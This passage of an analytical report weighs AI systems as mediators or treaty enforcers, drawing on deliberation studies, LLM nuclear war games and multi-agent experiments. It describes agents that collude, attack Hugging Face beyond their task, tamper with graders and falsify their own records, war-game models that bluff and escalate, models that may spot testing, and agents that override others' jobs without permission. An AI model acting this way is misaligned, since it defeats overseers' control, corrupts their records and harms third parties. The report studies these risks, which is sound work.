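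Groups of about five British adults discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each question took about 15 minutes:

1. Each member privately wrote a short opinion.
2. One language model drafted many possible group statements. A second model predicted how each member would rank them, and the system used these predictions to hold a simulated election.
3. The members ranked the best statements and privately criticised the winner.
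4. The system wrote new statements that took account of the criticisms, and the members ranked those too.
5. The members chose between the original winner and the revised one. They preferred the revised one about two-thirds of the time.

To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six and made one member of each group the mediator. These mediators received training and a bonus for each statement the group liked best. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the amateur mediator's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were about a fifth longer, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after a correction for length. Outside raters found them clearer and more informative, but no fairer as summaries of what the group thought.

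The effect on people's opinions matters more for peace than the quality of the writing. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 23% to 39%. Groups whose members only read each other's opinions did not move closer together. But opinions also converged when a human mediator had written the preferred statement, so the procedure may have contributed more than the AI. The AI's statements represented minority opinions at least in proportion to their size. Minorities made up 29% of the divided groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones.

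Tessler and colleagues then held an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the British population. Opinion shifted in a consistent direction on five of the nine questions, including prisons and asylum, but did not shift on Brexit. Of the nine, Brexit is probably the most like the subject of a peace negotiation, because people had already taken sides.

The study supports using AI as a mediator, but only in a mild setting. The researchers had screened out questions likely to provoke abuse, and the AI could not check facts. Participants lost no land, money or safety by endorsing a statement, and they did not have to act on it afterwards. The results therefore do not show whether an AI could verify or enforce an agreement.

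Later work has mostly clarified what the machine achieves. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) explains that "common ground" means propositions that people accept for the purposes of a conversation, without necessarily believing them. Such common ground can prepare the way for a negotiation but cannot replace one. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes Volpe's objection that a system built to maximise consensus may conflict with deliberation, in which people are free to go on disagreeing. In peace talks, such a system could produce a text that everybody endorses because it is vague about what they are fighting over.

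People may also refuse to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports a separate study in which participants were less willing to join a deliberation if an AI facilitated it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. A mediator needs the consent of both sides, so the more suspicious side can reject an AI mediator however well it performs.

The United Nations has used a simpler kind of AI in real peace processes. In 2020 the office of its envoy for Yemen consulted more than 500 Yemenis online, and its mission in Libya held a similar consultation with about 1,000 Libyans. Software from the company Remesh sorted the participants' typed answers and estimated how many of the others would agree with each one. This helped UN staff quickly learn what people outside the talks wanted, which is a much smaller task than finding terms that armed rivals will accept. Human diplomats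 still did the negotiating, and most of the participants were not commanders who could order a ceasefire.

### Simulated crises

An AI that enforced a treaty might have only minutes to decide how to respond to an attack. Researchers can't test this in a real crisis, so they use war games.

In an early study from 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put copies of the same language model in charge of eight imaginary countries. The models chose from a list of actions, from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models tested escalated at least some of the time, in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Another team compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and the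 wording of the scenario strongly affected their choices.

Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, ran a longer and more elaborate simulation with newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear superpowers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and chose a public signal and a private action. These didn't have to match, so a model could signal restraint while preparing an attack. The 30 or so possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time, and occasionally an accident replaced a model's choice with a more violent one. Only the model whose choice was replaced was told it was an accident.

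The models bluffed without being told to and reasoned in detail about what their opponents believed. They showed little sign of the taboo that has kept human governments from using nuclear weapons since 1945, although all-out nuclear attacks were rare. Threats led opponents to escalate more often than to comply. No model gave way to its opponent or withdrew, even under severe pressure, though some reduced the level of violence.

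Deadlines changed the models' behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4 won every game against a rival model when there was no deadline, but only a third of those with one. GPT-5.2 won none of its games without a deadline and 75% of those with one. Payne describes a model that seemed passive until a deadline threatened it with defeat, when it became willing to launch strategic nuclear weapons. The samples are small, and GPT-5.2 played only four games without a deadline. But if an AI's restraint depends on whether it faces a deadline, an adversary could change its behaviour by issuing an ultimatum.

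Payne also found that conflict in his games sped up when both sides had a reputation for doing what they signalled. This complicates the theory of treaty enforcement, in which credible promises prevent wars. The result is compatible with the theory, because the models were mostly making credible threats rather than promises. But an enforcer would have to make both, since its promise to protect one state is a threat against another.

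The models' behavior in a simulation may not predict what they would do when the stakes are real. A person who launches missiles in a board game would not necessarily do so in office. The models may have been imitating the many thrillers and strategy books in their training data, in which crises usually get worse. The tournament's design may also have encouraged escalation, since every game had a winner and 86% ended in a knockout. Payne thinks such simulations are useful only if researchers calibrate them against human reasoning, but no humans played in his tournament.

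The objection is a good reason not to read the results as a forecast of how often an AI would start a nuclear war. But anyone who wants to put an AI in command needs positive evidence of restraint, and these games provide none. The games are most relevant to an AI that controls weapons or advises someone who does. They are less relevant to a neutral enforcer, since each of Payne's models was trying to win for its own country, and barely relevant to a mediator.

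### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill in which an agent has to break into a piece of software through a particular weakness. Each agent was supposed to work in isolation, but a large number ignored the limits of the assignment. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what they did.

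The test's designers had unintentionally included some impossible tasks. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat and discovered that other agents were running at the same time. One set up a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. Over the next few days, about 1,200 agents used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. The attack seems to have been aimed mainly at learning how the automatic scorer worked, rather than at stealing the answers. OpenAI did not know its agents were hacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

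The incident is the most direct evidence so far on whether an AI would stay within a mandate. METR found that the agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside the scope of their tasks. A treaty enforcer that behaved this way would knowingly act outside what the states had authorised.

The agents also pursued a passing score instead of the skill it was supposed to measure. They considered replacing the software they were meant to break into, altering their records and interfering with the grading. An AI that had to keep treaty violations at zero could similarly tamper with the sensors that detect violations instead of preventing them.

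Cooperation between the agents made the problem worse. Some risked failing their own tasks by taking part in experiments, because the results would help the group. One agent became a coordinator and, while active, sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board. Of 30 agents METR picked at random, nine had received work traceable to the coordinator. Designs for a lasting AI guardian often depend on AI systems checking each other, as in the regime that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman described. Here, agents that OpenAI had tried to keep apart found each other and worked together against the check.

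METR's investigation also suggests that it is hard to verify what AI agents have done. The agents did extensive research on how to falsify their own records, and METR found small falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. It had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts, so it left much of the analysis to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. Anyone inspecting an AI peacekeeper would probably have the same difficulty, because the records would be too long for people to read and partly written by the AI itself.

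METR's access was unusually good but still limited. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and concentrated on 7 to 13 July, so they did not examine earlier incidents in training or a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. Their data left out a small part of the activity. OpenAI could remove non-public information, although METR says that no removals affected its conclusions apart from the redactions it points out. METR used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It acknowledges that it did not want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators and that this influenced some wording decisions, but it stands by its findings.

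The incident differs from peacekeeping in ways that could make it overstate or understate the risk. OpenAI had told these agents to break into software, so they were already closer to hacking another target than a treaty monitor would be. But they had only a few days, and the attack wound down after many of their runs ended on 12 July. An enforcer would run for years and have far more power from the start. Chan and colleagues warn that more capable systems might keep operating outside their developers' computers, in networks that are hard to contain. The incident is not evidence against AI mediators, because a mediator that exceeded its instructions could do little harm if both sides remained free to ignore it.

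### Safety that depends on weakness

The Hugging Face incident involved OpenAI's agents, but METR has raised a more general concern about how companies judge whether their models are safe. In its *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims of their own. It claimed, among other things, that the models probably had no strong hidden abilities, that it would probably have noticed severe and pervasive misalignment, and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm from the kinds of misalignment it knew about.

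Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave much less credit to safeguards or alignment training. They considered the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Confidential examples also gave them a lower opinion of the company's monitoring than public information alone would have.

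This reason for confidence would not apply to an AI enforcer, because a system that could deter or disarm a great power would need the abilities whose absence makes current models fairly safe. Its builders would have to rely on alignment and monitoring, the parts of the case that METR found weakest. A mediator, or a verifier that can only read sensor data and report a yes or no, needs much less dangerous abilities.

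Testing an enforcer before giving it power would help only if it behaved the same way afterwards. Anthropic lists two reasons it might not. Models may recognise that they are being tested more often than the company believes, and their abilities and tendencies may change suddenly as they get larger. The first problem also affects Payne's war games, since a model that knows a crisis is fictional may behave more or less aggressively than it would in a real one.

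Jurkovic and colleagues call their review "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication but removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. The review covers a single company's models at one point in 2026, so it can't establish that alignment will remain the weaker safeguard. But it does mean that a good safety record so far is weak evidence about a much stronger system.

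### One AI or a team

Two studies from late 2026 are relevant to I. J. Good's preference for one machine over several, although both compare a single agent with a team in settings that have little to do with war.

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied agents with a common goal. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. The agents couldn't do both, so they had to choose between safety and cost. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis, and even a program that treated 27 of them and nobody else would cost $1,445 per patient.

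A single agent usually gave more weight to safety than a team did. Each team had a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model, and each programmer wrote one part of the program. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's, so it missed about 16 or 17 more of the 28 patients with sepsis. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only one to five points for two less capable models. On another task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of any model, so how a model behaves alone, or in one kind of team, is a poor guide to how it will behave in another kind of team.

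Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a crowd to leave a problem to somebody else. Agents in teams were less likely to test whether the finished program was safe, and more often ignored the problems they did find, explained them away or treated them as another agent's job. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July went beyond their assignments, while these kept so strictly to theirs that none of them looked after the patients. An enforcer would have to avoid both failures, and a written mandate that prevents one may encourage the other.

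Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably close the gap, nor did telling every programmer they were personally responsible for safety. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down what safety required and to give one programmer the job of ensuring it, with authority to change anyone's work.

These results are useful for designing an enforcer, which would probably consist of many agents. One of them should be clearly responsible for the treaty as a whole. The study is less informative about relations between states, because its agents had no conflicting interests. All the models also came from Anthropic, and the researchers simply took the single agent's choice as the standard for good behaviour.

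*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tests how agents handle conflicting interests when several people share something scarce, such as computing time or a doctor's calendar. Either one agent coordinated for everybody, or each person had their own agent. The table gives results for two Claude models when the separate agents could talk to each other.

| Shared resource | Measure | Opus 5: coordinator | Opus 5: separate agents | Sonnet 5: coordinator | Sonnet 5: separate agents |
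|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight computing budget | Value of finished work, as a share of the maximum | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for testing software before a release | Value of accepted changes, as a share of the maximum | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Full calendar at a clinic | Urgent patients seen in time, with the displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In a fourth setting, with shared food orders and travel bookings, the coordinator satisfied a particular user's request about twice as often as the separate agents did.

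Larger groups did worse partly because fewer agents acted. When the number of people sharing the computing budget rose from four to sixteen, the proportion of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. In the clinic cases where patients' details arrived in separate calls, at least one Opus 5 agent eventually had all the relevant facts for 80% of the patients the team failed, so better information would not always have helped. Peacekeeping by inspection could fail in the same way, because reliable knowledge of a violation does not guarantee that anyone will respond.

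The GPT and Qwen agents used force in a small way, cancelling or cutting back other people's computing jobs without permission about four to seven times per run. Opus 5 never did this. Runs with this kind of interference usually produced more total value than runs of the same scenario without it. An AI ruler that judged itself only by total value could therefore find a reason to override the people it was supposed to serve.

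Arrangements other than a single AI in charge also worked. Adding a leader to the group that shared the computing budget improved the result at every group size, even when the leader could only give advice. When told to rank jobs by value, groups of four and eight did better than the coordinator. In the software queue, Opus 5 agents did about as well without a leader once they all knew the order of priority. The clinic agents also outperformed the coordinator after Paliskara and colleagues gave them stricter rules about booking urgent patients. These results favour a mediator or a clear set of shared rules over an AI ruler, at least where everyone accepts the rules.

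The agents in these experiments got their priorities from the researchers, whereas governments would have to negotiate theirs. The coordinator could also take each person's request at face value, which a mediator between rival states could not safely do. The study included no weapons and no participant that could expect to dominate the others later, so it can't test whether an AI could hold a rising power to its promises.

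The same difference matters for *Habermolt* (2026), which proposes giving each person an AI representative in political deliberation. An AI mediator can combine thousands of opinions, but people have limited time to read and reply, so representatives could do this for them. If governments used such representatives in peace talks, more people could take part. The representatives might also stall, override each other or make false claims. Paliskara and colleagues observed all three behaviors among agents dividing up a budget or a calendar, where the stakes were lower.
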